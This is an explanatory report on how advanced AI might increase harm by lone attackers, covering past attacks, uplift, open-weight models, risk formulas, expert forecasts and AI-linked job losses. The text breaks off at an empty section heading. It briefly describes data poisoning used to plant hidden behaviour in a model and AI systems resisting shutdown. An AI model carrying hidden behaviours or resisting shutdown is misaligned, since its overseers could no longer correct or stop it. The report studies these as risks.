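# Malicious Use of Advanced AI by Individuals: Threat Pathways, Risk Drivers and the Evidence

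## Who acts alone, and what AI could change

Malicious use of artificial intelligence by individuals means one person deliberately using AI systems to do serious harm to others. These systems are mostly large language models, which most people know as chatbots. They learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and hold conversations. Attackers acting alone have usually been able to do less damage than organised groups, partly because they lacked skill and help, and AI might provide some of both.

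In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) set out an early framework. They defined malicious use as any practice meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They expected AI to lower the cost of attacks by doing work that otherwise needs human labour and expertise, so that more people could carry out a given attack, more often and against more targets. Their analysis covered organisations as well as individuals. It excluded indirect threats such as mass unemployment, though they called these real and urgent.

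A lone actor is a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group, whatever the motive. This excludes states, which have laboratories and armies, and organised groups, which can divide the work and train recruits. It also excludes accidents, since nobody intends them. Researchers do not agree on the term. *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, a review of 109 sources by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, found that some definitions allow for one or two helpers while others rule out any outside support, and that some require a political or religious aim. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*, a 2023 article on a shooting at Aarhus University, uses a definition with no ideological test, which has the advantage of including people who attack without such an aim. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a review from December 2025, opens with the attack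 in Southport, England, where a young man stabbed 11 children and two adults at a dance class, killing three girls. Britain's prime minister spoke afterwards of offenders "fixated on violence for its own sake".

### Motive, ability and opportunity

An attack needs a motive, the ability to carry it out and an opportunity. The motive often begins with a grievance, which is a real or perceived wrong that a person blames on someone or something. Ability covers weapons, knowledge, skill, money and time. Opportunity means that a target is within reach and nobody foresees or stops the attack.

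*Lone actor terrorist attack planning and preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examines 55 lone actors in Europe and North America and treats motivation and capability as separate conditions. It argues that a person poses a real threat only if they have both, and that many people who issue threats have no means of acting on them. But the two conditions also reinforce each other. People who see no way to succeed tend to lose motivation, so a tool that makes an attack look feasible could strengthen the motive before it adds any skill.

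AI could affect these conditions through six pathways, or routes by which it could lead to more, or worse, harm by individuals. Displacement and persuasion mainly affect motive. Someone who loses a job to automation may come to blame an employer, the technology or society, and a chatbot that agrees with everything may deepen a grievance or help create one. Access to weapons and attacks on infrastructure concern ability. A model might explain biology to someone who never studied it, or find weaknesses in the software that runs a hospital.

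Opaque behaviour and shutdown resistance can make harm harder to foresee and stop. Developers cannot fully determine what a model has learned, which leaves room for data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to teach the model a hidden behaviour. In principle, one person could use this to put a fault into a system that thousands of others rely on. An AI system resists shutdown when it interferes with an attempt to stop it. If an attacker had launched such a system, arresting the attacker might not end the attack. A driver is any condition that raises the risk along a pathway, such as job loss or a model without protections.

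A crude formula helps separate the pathways. The yearly harm from lone actors is roughly N × t × s × d, where N is the number of people who want to do serious harm, t the share who try, s the share of attempts that succeed and d the average damage per success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to kill, 1% try, half of those succeed and each successful attacker kills two people, for a total of 10 deaths. If AI raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, deaths rise to 12. If it instead lets just one of the five successful attackers kill 100 people, deaths rise to 108. Much of the disagreement about AI and lone actors arises because people have different changes in mind. The formula treats its terms as independent, but the link between confidence and motive in the work of Schuurman and colleagues suggests that they are not.

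### Three attackers before AI

Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who had taught at Berkeley, sent or delivered bombs in the United States from 1978 to 1995. According to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), he killed three people and injured 24; Time counts 16 bombs and 23 wounded. He lived as a recluse in a Montana cabin, and a task force that grew to more than 150 full-time staff could not identify him from the physical evidence. He seems to have had no teacher. The FBI calls his first bomb primitive, and his journals, some 40,000 handwritten pages, included records of his experiments. Much of what he learned that way was probably tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain by doing and can hardly put into words. He learned slowly, averaging fewer than one bomb a year. His wish to explain himself ended the campaign, because his brother came forward after two newspapers published his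 35,000-word essay in 1995.

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American media offices and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The US Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as the FBI was preparing charges, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011), so no court tested the case against him. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a National Research Council committee found the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the attribution is right, the attacker's ability came from his profession, which gave him training that few people with a grudge have. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, writing in CTC Sentinel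 (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, think that attacks with chemical, biological and radiological weapons are so rare largely because the weapons are hard to make and use.

Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011, eight with a car bomb in Oslo and 69 by shooting on the island of Utøya. Kenyon and colleagues report that, by his own account, he had thought about the plot for almost a decade and spent at least a year on direct planning. He used conventional weapons, and the number he killed depended heavily on opportunity. According to DW's *Oslo attacks 'preventable'* (2012), an independent commission concluded that security measures already adopted could have prevented the bombing and that the police could realistically have reached the island sooner.

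An AI adviser might have shortened Kaczynski's years of trial and error, or some of Breivik's preparation. A professional microbiologist would have had the least to learn from it.

### Lone actors as a class

Schuurman and colleagues single out Kaczynski and Breivik as exceptional in both their isolation and their capability, so the two men are poor guides to other lone actors. Most lone attacks are crude. In earlier research that Schuurman and colleagues cite, lone attacks killed an average of 0.62 people each, compared with about 1.60 for group attacks. They suspect that limited skill with weapons explains part of the gap. Only 35% of the 55 lone actors they studied had taken firearms training, although they found no information for another 29%.

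Lone actors in the United States are one exception to the low average. They kill significantly more people per attack than lone actors elsewhere, and one explanation is that firearms are easier to get in the United States. If so, the same sort of person does more harm with a better tool, which is also the worry about AI. The comparison is loose, since countries differ in much besides their gun laws. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian discuss another difference in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Even very violent groups are restrained by having supporters they do not want to kill, while a nihilistic individual who hates society as a whole has no such supporters.

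Motives are usually mixed. Corner, McEwan and Logan (2023), in *Grievance-fueled violence*, describe a growing view among researchers that political ideology, criminal intent and personal motives are often hard to separate. In the review by Kenyon and colleagues, many attackers had expressed a personal grievance in the language of an extremist cause. Personal crises such as a bereavement, a divorce or a family quarrel recur across cases. In 44% of their cases, Schuurman and colleagues could identify a trigger event that came before planning began. Roughly 40% of lone-actor terrorists in the studies reviewed had a mental disorder, a higher share than among members of terrorist groups, though Kenyon and colleagues warn against treating mental illness as the cause.

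The evidence does not provide a profile that could identify lone actors. Most are men under 50, but so are most other offenders. *The Base Rate Study* (2020) compared lone-actor terrorists with a survey of 2,108 people from the general population and found that the terrorists more often had criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder or no job. These traits are still poor predictors, because nearly everyone who has them harms nobody. Research on job loss has the same problem.

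Lone actors are less solitary than the name suggests. In Schuurman and colleagues' sample, 62% had contact with radicals or extremists, and 29% received help with their preparations, including guidance on weapons. A chatbot could provide some of this help. Leakage means an attacker's disclosure of intent to others before an attack, though researchers often also use the word for disclosure of extremist beliefs or preparations. In the same sample, 86% had told others of their radical convictions, but only 26% had revealed a specific plan.

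Other counts of leakage vary widely. Kenyon and colleagues cite 46% for a European sample and 76% for American cases after the September 2001 attacks. Part of the difference must come from what each team counted. Case selection also affects the counts. Schuurman and colleagues chose most of their cases for the amount of information available on the planning, and people who confide in nobody leave less of it. Some of those people are among the most dangerous. Leakage gives friends, relatives and the police a chance to step in, but a person may now confide in a chatbot instead, as some recent attackers did.

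### Uplift and its counterfactual

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have used. Suppose 100 novices try to adjust the gears on a bicycle with a chatbot's help, and 60 succeed. Another 100 try with a search engine and repair videos, and 50 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points. This figure depends heavily on what the comparison group can use. If that group had no help at all, perhaps only 15 would succeed, and the chatbot would seem to add 45 points.

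The comparison stands in for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the person had not had AI. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, who either used the chatbot or did not. A trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without AI can estimate the average difference it makes. A police file may clearly show that a suspect asked a chatbot for advice, but it can't be used to estimate that difference.

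AI's effect on lone actors has to be compared with what they can already do using the internet. One British study of 223 terrorist offenders, which Kenyon and colleagues cite, found lone actors 2.64 times as likely as group members to learn online. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin emphasize this comparison in CTC Sentinel. On current evidence, they argue, generative AI helps terrorists do familiar things such as research and propaganda more efficiently, but there is little evidence that it gives them new capabilities. They also separate three questions that people often conflate: what a tool can do, whether an attacker can readily get and use it, and what effect it has in practice.

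A novice can get correct instructions from a chatbot and still make mistakes in carrying them out. Byman and Subrahmanian note in the CSIS brief that untrained attackers often fail through stress, inexperience or poor logistics, which AI cannot remove. They expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. In the formula above, this increases s, and even a small increase means more deaths.

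### Who controls the model

How much uplift a person can get depends partly on who runs the model. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can filter its answers, suspend accounts and train it to refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards against misuse are imperfect, but the developer can improve them after a failure.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter, so its developer can no longer restrict its use, see what users ask or close their accounts. People who alter the files may also alter the model's trained refusals. On 26 May 2026 Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted 368,944 text-generation models, according to the CSIS brief. That count includes small models and modified copies as well as powerful models, so it measures availability rather than danger. However, Byman and Subrahmanian think the newest of these models are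 probably not far behind those of the large companies.

AI agents could ease another limit on people acting alone, which is a shortage of labour. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code, with little human input. It does some of the work that a chatbot, which gives advice, would leave to the user. This makes the most difference when the whole task takes place on a computer, as in hacking. When a task involves handling materials, a person still has to do that part.

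### Kinds of evidence

Claims about the six pathways rest on very different kinds of evidence, and a method that suits one question may be useless for another.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and forecasts | By what steps could AI widen the harm one person can do? | Whether this is happening |
| Population data | Do job loss and grievance go together with violence? | What moved any one attacker |
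| Case reports | How did a particular attacker use AI? | What the attacker would have done without it |
| Covert tests | How does a chatbot respond to someone posing as an attacker? | Whether the answers would help a real one |
| Controlled trials | How much better do novices do with AI than with other resources? | How determined attackers would do over months |
| Records of deployed systems | What misuse have companies and investigators caught? | How much they missed |
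| Experiments on models | Can a model hide a behaviour or resist shutdown under set conditions? | How often this happens in ordinary use |

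## Arguments and forecasts about wider access to dangerous abilities

Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and most of them do not know how. The theoretical case for worrying about lone actors using AI is that it could give them this knowledge, even if no one's motives changed.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic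 default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to produce. He imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. Governments might have closed physics departments or confiscated glass, but the secret would have got out eventually, and the materials were everywhere. He expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who simply wanted to see what would happen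 would have destroyed many cities.

The argument that wider access is dangerous rests on the law of large numbers. If each person has a tiny chance of wanting to destroy civilisation, a large enough population will contain people who want to. Bostrom calls those who would act to do so, even at high cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". If only a few hundred specialists have a destructive ability, probably none of them is in this group, but if hundreds of millions of people have it, some of them almost certainly are.

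An attack that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If the same team could, with the same effort, release a pathogen that kills billions, one success would be enough, and civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He treats his "vulnerable world hypothesis" as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis concerns some technology that people may one day invent, and it does not settle whether chatbots would hasten that invention.

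Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) apply similar reasoning to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, so if AI assistants increase that number by orders of magnitude, the risk rises by the same factor.

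Proportionality is a strong assumption because it requires newcomers to be as likely to attack, and as likely to succeed, as the 30,000 people who already have the ability. A newcomer with an AI assistant will probably succeed less often than a trained virologist. It is harder to judge which group is more likely to attack. Years of training may screen out some unstable people, but they didn't screen out Bruce Ivins, if the Justice Department was right that he mailed the anthrax letters of 2001.

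Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that people who mean no harm could release a dangerous model by mistake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 research teams each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and that each team has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that its model is safe to publish. If the teams err independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 64%. The least cautious team in effect decides for everyone, and if it publishes an open-weight model, it cannot undo the release.

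The most extreme version of the argument concerns events that kill all or almost all humans. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts such events by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, individuals or an AI system. In the scenario about individuals, small groups have AI assistants. Realistic simulations of the world become cheap, users compete to stage the worst atrocities in them, and jokes about destroying humanity make it harder to notice people who mean it. Several groups then rehearse a global attack in simulation until they have worked out everything that could go wrong.

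Critch and Tsimerman offer this story to people who ask how AI could possibly lead to extinction, and do not estimate its probability. The rehearsal is its weakest step, because a simulation can expose only the failures its makers have modelled. Byman and Subrahmanian point out in the CSIS brief that success in simulated biology does not necessarily lead to a working weapon.

### Multiplying the chances

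The simple formula for yearly harm began with N, the number of people who want to do serious harm. Splitting N in two shows what wider access does:

expected successful attacks a year = people with access × share with intent × share of those who attempt × share of attempts that succeed

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1 billion people can use a capable AI system and 1 in 10 million of them, or 100 people, want to commit a mass killing. If 20% of those 100 people try in a given year, there are 20 attempts. If 5% of attempts succeed, there is one successful attack a year.

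| Case | People with access | Share with intent | Share who attempt | Share who succeed | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 20% | 5% | 1 |
| Success doubles | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Intent rises by 10% | 1 billion | 1.1 in 10 million | 20% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Both changes | 1 billion | 1.1 in 10 million | 20% | 10% | 2.2 |
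| Far fewer people have access | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 20% | 5% | 0.01 |

The bottom row shows Bostrom's point in reverse. When the number of people able to use the system rises from 10 million to a billion, successful attacks go from about one a century to about one a year, even though nobody has become more hostile. The chance of at least one success in a given year rises from about 1% to 63%.

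Because the terms multiply, changes along different pathways reinforce each other. The effect is small in the table, where the two changes together give 2.2 attacks rather than the 2.1 that adding the separate increases would give. It grows quickly as the changes get larger. Doubling three of the terms gives eight attacks a year, while adding the three separate increases would give four.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) makes a broader argument of this form. In a polycrisis, several harms interact and together do much more damage than they would separately. The harms he lists include wider access to weapons and unemployment caused by automation. In the formula, automation might raise the share of people with intent if job loss breeds grievance, and chatbots might raise the share of attempts that succeed. The 2018 framework of Brundage and colleagues,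 which leaves out mass unemployment, covers only the second effect. Bales aims to show only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to investigate. He sets aside ways AI might reduce the same harms, so his argument gives no estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

The terms also affect one another. Brundage and colleagues expect AI to increase attackers' anonymity and their psychological distance from victims, which could raise the share who attempt an attack by making some people more willing to act. Someone who sends a machine to kill need not be present or look at the victim. Wider access probably also lowers the average rate of success, because the people it adds are less skilled than those who had the ability before.

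The success rate depends on every step of an attack going right. An attack with ten steps, each with a 60% chance of success, succeeds about 0.6% of the time. If each step has an 80% chance, the figure rises to about 11%. But if AI raises nine of the steps to 95% and leaves the tenth, perhaps the handling of some material, at 5%, the attack succeeds only about 3% of the time. Much of the dispute about AI and weapons is over whether such a step remains, and trials that measure how much AI helps novices in a laboratory provide direct evidence on that question.

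The expected harm from attacks is the number of successful attacks multiplied by the average harm each one does, and rare but very deadly attacks can account for most of it. If 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks kill two people and the remaining one kills a million, the average is about 1,002 deaths per attack. At one successful attack a year, nearly all the expected deaths come from a kind of attack that happens about once in a thousand years, and a decade of records has a 99% chance of containing no example of it. If only 1 in 100,000 successful attacks killed a million people, the average would drop to about 12 deaths per attack, but the decade of records would almost certainly look the same. Two people can therefore agree about every past attack and still disagree about the expected harm by a factor of about 80.

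### A worse worst case or an easier ordinary attack

People who warn that AI makes lone actors more dangerous may mean that it raises the worst harm one person could do, or that it lowers the skill needed for an ordinary attack. Brundage and colleagues included both possibilities in their scenarios. One person launching many armed drones could do damage that formerly took a group, and a rifle that aims itself would give an unskilled person the ability of a trained marksman.

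The two claims differ in kind and in the amount of harm they describe. In the earlier example, a better success rate added two deaths, while a single far deadlier attack added 98. A police force planning for next year still has good reason to concentrate on ordinary attacks, but a government thinking about the rest of the century might care much more about the worst case.

The claims also concern different users. Lower skill requirements matter most to novices. A higher ceiling may matter most to people with training, because they can use advanced help and are more likely to notice when it is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment as evidence that AI could raise the ceiling. Researchers altered a drug-discovery system to design toxic molecules, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical agents. These were computer designs that someone would still have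 had to make, so the experiment is relevant to what an expert might attempt but provides little evidence about novices.

Broekaert and Clarke conclude in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026) that AI makes worst-case scenarios involving the Islamic State and its supporters more severe, but only moderately raises the severity of likelier ones, such as propaganda and attack planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects. Their evidence comes mostly from this one movement's propaganda and online forums. In the forums, they found serious talk about using AI in attacks more often than signs that anyone had done so.

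### What attackers have done with new technology

The record of terrorism suggests that attackers do not seek the most destructive methods available. Guns and several types of bomb account for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to the CSIS brief. The ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, reported after its annual conference that attacks in Europe mainly involve individuals using simple, easily accessible weapons (ICCT, 2025). Byman and Subrahmanian argue that groups prefer familiar weapons because a new type of bomb that does not explode wastes scarce money and time, and experimenting exposes them to surveillance.

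Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, in their CTC Sentinel article *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), add that terrorists rarely innovate at the frontiers of knowledge and instead find new uses for what is cheap and within reach. The attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, which Broekaert and Clarke discuss, fits this description. The attacker scouted the area with smart glasses and used a rental service and an electric truck, but his method of attack was very simple: he drove the truck into a crowd.

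Attackers' preference for simple methods is good evidence against expecting widespread use of exotic weapons. It is weaker evidence that attackers won't use chatbots, which are cheap and easy to get. An attacker can ask a chatbot for help with an ordinary attack and still use simple methods. Attackers may also prefer simple methods because complicated ones have been so hard, and that preference could change if complicated methods become easier.

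Complex plots still occur, according to ICCT, but the authorities now disrupt most of them early, which is another reason they are rarely carried out. People who plan an attack together have to communicate, and that gives the police something to find. Broekaert and Clarke think chatbots could ease this problem for attackers, depending on how developers set them up. If a chatbot replaced an accomplice, a plot might become more capable without becoming more visible, though a company that runs the chatbot may see the attacker's messages.

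Attackers sometimes master new technology. Broekaert and Clarke describe a process in which attackers start with flawed experiments and refine them repeatedly until they achieve a breakthrough, after which the authorities work out how to respond. The Islamic State developed an armed drone programme without state backing. It also built increasingly lethal vehicle bombs, but their quality had declined by the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had been killed. This suggests that written instructions were not enough to replace the practical knowledge the group had lost. A lone actor is badly placed to learn by trial and error, since a first failure may well end in arrest or death.

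The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the hardest case for both sides. It wanted to bring about the end of the world, which makes it a fair example of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. It had many scientists and engineers and sought both nuclear and biological weapons. On 20 March 1995, five of its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and, by Hendrycks and colleagues' count, seriously injuring 5,800. Its work on biological weapons never led to an attack on that scale. Anders Behring Breivik killed more people, 77, working alone with a bomb and guns.

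Aum Shinrikyo's record is a fair reason for scepticism, because even a determined group with scientific training fell far short of what it wanted, and one person with a chatbot has much less to work with. But the cult also shows that people with apocalyptic aims exist and can recruit experts. AI can now help with some of the problems that may stall such a project. Byman and Subrahmanian report assessments in which advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures, though they still list practical skill, equipment, materials and organisation as major constraints. Such an adviser would have helped Aum, but nobody can say how much, and Aum already had laboratory workers.

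Some past warnings have also been false alarms. Glazzard and colleagues recall that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the public case for invading Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist attacks made with "a few key strokes on the computer". Glazzard and colleagues report that nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and in the meantime terrorists were killing people with knives and vehicles. Money and time spent on speculative threats are unavailable for familiar ones, and Glazzard and colleagues fear that public alarm could reinforce itself and push governments into bad decisions.

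How much this history counts against the alarms depends on how large a risk they implied. If terrorists had had a 10% chance each year of carrying out a destructive cyberattack, the chance of seeing none in 20 years would be only about one in eight. At 0.1% a year, 20 years without an attack would be almost certain. The record therefore clearly counts against the view that such an attack was imminent, but it hardly weakens the claim that a very rare event could kill a great many people.

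Broekaert and Clarke make a related criticism of terrorism research as a whole. They use the term technological determinism for its habit of portraying extremists as quick and skilful adopters, the authorities as slow, and every new tool as a turning point. The summary of *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors* likewise says that adoption depends heavily on context, including a group's strategy, resources and relationships. A model's abilities therefore do not determine the value of any term in the formula. A tool can be available for years before the people who might misuse it find a reason to, and some never do.

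### Defenders with the same tools

AI also helps the people trying to stop attacks. Byman and Subrahmanian expect security agencies to use it to spot suspicious purchases and unusual travel, and to connect scattered information. They see this as part of a long cycle of adaptation. When the Provisional IRA used homemade bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, the British developed ways to inspect and disarm them remotely. In the formula, better defence lowers the share of attempts that succeed, which could cancel out attackers' gains.

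The effect of wider access probably varies by field. A program that finds weaknesses in software is as useful to owners who want to repair them as to intruders. In one of Brundage and colleagues' fictional scenarios, such programs first make major corporations' systems safer. Organised criminals then use the programs to attack older phones and household devices that lack up-to-date software. Average security can rise while the least protected people become easier targets.

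Biology looks less favourable to defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an attacker has the advantage there because an infection can spread around the world before an effective response is ready. The omicron variant of the coronavirus infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. The cycle of adaptation that Byman and Subrahmanian describe also depends on defenders surviving each attack and learning from it. That works for bombs but offers little protection against an attack that causes enormous harm the first time.

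Bostrom therefore considers drastic remedies. He argues that a general ability to cope with black balls of this type would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, perhaps in place before the dangerous invention arrives. Narrower measures could give partial protection against particular dangers, such as background checks for workers in some laboratories or limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Universal surveillance might also create new grievances, and so raise the share of people who intend harm while lowering the share who succeed.

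### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set out to rank AI risks, which the International AI Safety Report and others had already catalogued. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the members who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

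With no new measures, the panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. With pragmatic measures, the estimate was 12%. If the risk were the same each year, these estimates would equal about 4.6% and 2.5% a year. The estimates were almost identical for dangerous AI capabilities, a separate category that also includes accidents and systems acting against their developers' wishes. The panel gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with the measures in place.

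These figures all cover more than the chance that a lone actor will kill a million people. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, the category of weapons and cyberattacks ranges from states' autonomous weapons to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. The panel did not divide it up. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democratic norms, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it caused large enough losses.

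The panel's members are also specialists in AI risk, with no known record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. Others put themselves forward, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than those who do not. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event, the death of about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues consider their own results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that is a wide margin, since a tenth of 21% is about 2%.

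The fall from 21% to 12% reflects members' belief that safeguards would help, though risks that start high also have more room to fall. It doesn't show which safeguards they thought would help, because the study described the measures only briefly and members may have pictured quite different policies.

Nobody has a base rate for AI-enabled catastrophe. The panel's members mostly agreed that some substantial harm was likely, but they disagreed sharply about the probability of the very worst outcomes. In the invented example, this corresponds to the choice between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, which no record of past attacks could settle. Anonymous discussion can expose such a disagreement, but it doesn't provide new observations.

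Several terrorism researchers have published assessments since the survey ended in November 2025. They tend to start from past attacks and expect less dramatic changes than specialists in AI risk, who look more at what the systems may soon be able to do. Byman and Subrahmanian expect only modest gains for attackers but still think that even a small probability of catastrophe justifies continued vigilance. Broekaert and Clarke call it "almost certain" that more attackers and would-be attackers inspired by the Islamic State will ask ordinary chatbots for personal advice on planning. Unlike most forecasts of catastrophe, that prediction can be tested within a few years using court files and company records.

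## Statistics on job loss, grievance and violence

The argument that automation will make more people violent depends on three claims, which are that AI will put people out of work, that those people will blame someone for it, and that some of them will attack someone as a result. Economists and terrorism researchers have studied each of these steps, though mostly in populations that never encountered modern AI. Nobody has followed a large group of workers after they lost their jobs to AI, so the evidence has to come from studies of different countries, periods and kinds of harm.

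### From AI to job loss

Economists at Goldman Sachs count 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count includes only layoffs that a company announced and said were due to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). It leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It can also include layoffs that AI didn't cause, because a company that has lost customers or hired too many people may blame AI to make itself look better.

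The total of 208,000 layoffs is small next to ordinary turnover. It averages about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. If all 208,000 people had lost American jobs at once and found nothing else, the US unemployment rate would have risen by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. According to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), the rate was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But hiring was weak, with 6,000 jobs lost that month when forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000.

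The number of layoffs attributed to AI has varied widely from month to month. Lichtenberg cites Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and keeps its own count of layoffs. It recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of all announced cuts that month, but only 1,265 in October. The counts don't show whether companies replaced fewer people with AI in October or gave it as the reason less often.

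Other evidence suggests that AI is affecting jobs in a limited part of the economy. In December 2025, Goldman still found no economy-wide relationship between exposure to AI and how workers fared (Fortune, 2025). A year later, its economists found that the parts of the economy using more AI tended to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. The losses are in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Goldman memo from late October that added finance, telecommunications and administrative services. This is a correlation between industries, and AI may not explain all of it. Technology companies, for example, had other reasons to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

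Larger losses may come later. Lichtenberg (2026) reports Goldman's forecast that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and adds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until economic downturns. If they do so again, low job-loss counts in 2026 are a poor guide to the next recession, when many people would lose their jobs at once and few employers would be hiring.

### From job loss to grievance

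Job loss and resentment of AI can each occur without the other. In *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use in the Workplace* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 52% of American workers were worried about future AI use at work, but only 32% expected AI to leave fewer job opportunities for them personally. Some of the worry must therefore concern other people's jobs or something other than jobs.

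An NBC poll from March 2026 measured AI's net favourability, the share of people with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one. It was −44 among people aged 18 to 34 and −41 among women aged 18 to 49, but +2 among men over 50. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, cites the poll in a 2026 article and thinks these differences closely follow people's exposure to job loss. That may be true, but the groups differ in many other ways. The poll is also a poor guide to who might attack, because most lone actors are men, while women under 50 dislike AI about as much as any group in the poll.

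Disliking a technology is also much milder than feeling wronged by it. Research on social status comes closer to explaining how dislike might turn into grievance. *The politics of social status* (2017), by Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, draws on surveys from 20 developed democracies in which people placed themselves on a ladder of social standing. Those who placed themselves lower were more likely to support right-wing populist parties. In many of these countries, men without a university degree had moved down the ladder relative to other people since the late 1980s.

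Veilleux-Lepage applies this argument to AI. A worker replaced by a machine loses an income and the recognition that came with a skill, and may conclude that the skill was never worth much. This seems plausible, especially for people who spent years in training. But Gidron and Hall's surveys predate chatbots, and they explain voting, which is lawful and very common. Their work supports the claim that lost status leads to political anger, but not that it leads to violence.

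People can feel threatened by AI before they lose a job, and layoff statistics would not include them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs in several professions within one to five years. A student who believes him may feel wronged before applying for a first job, and may know whom to blame, because the warning came from someone who builds the technology.

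### From grievance to violence

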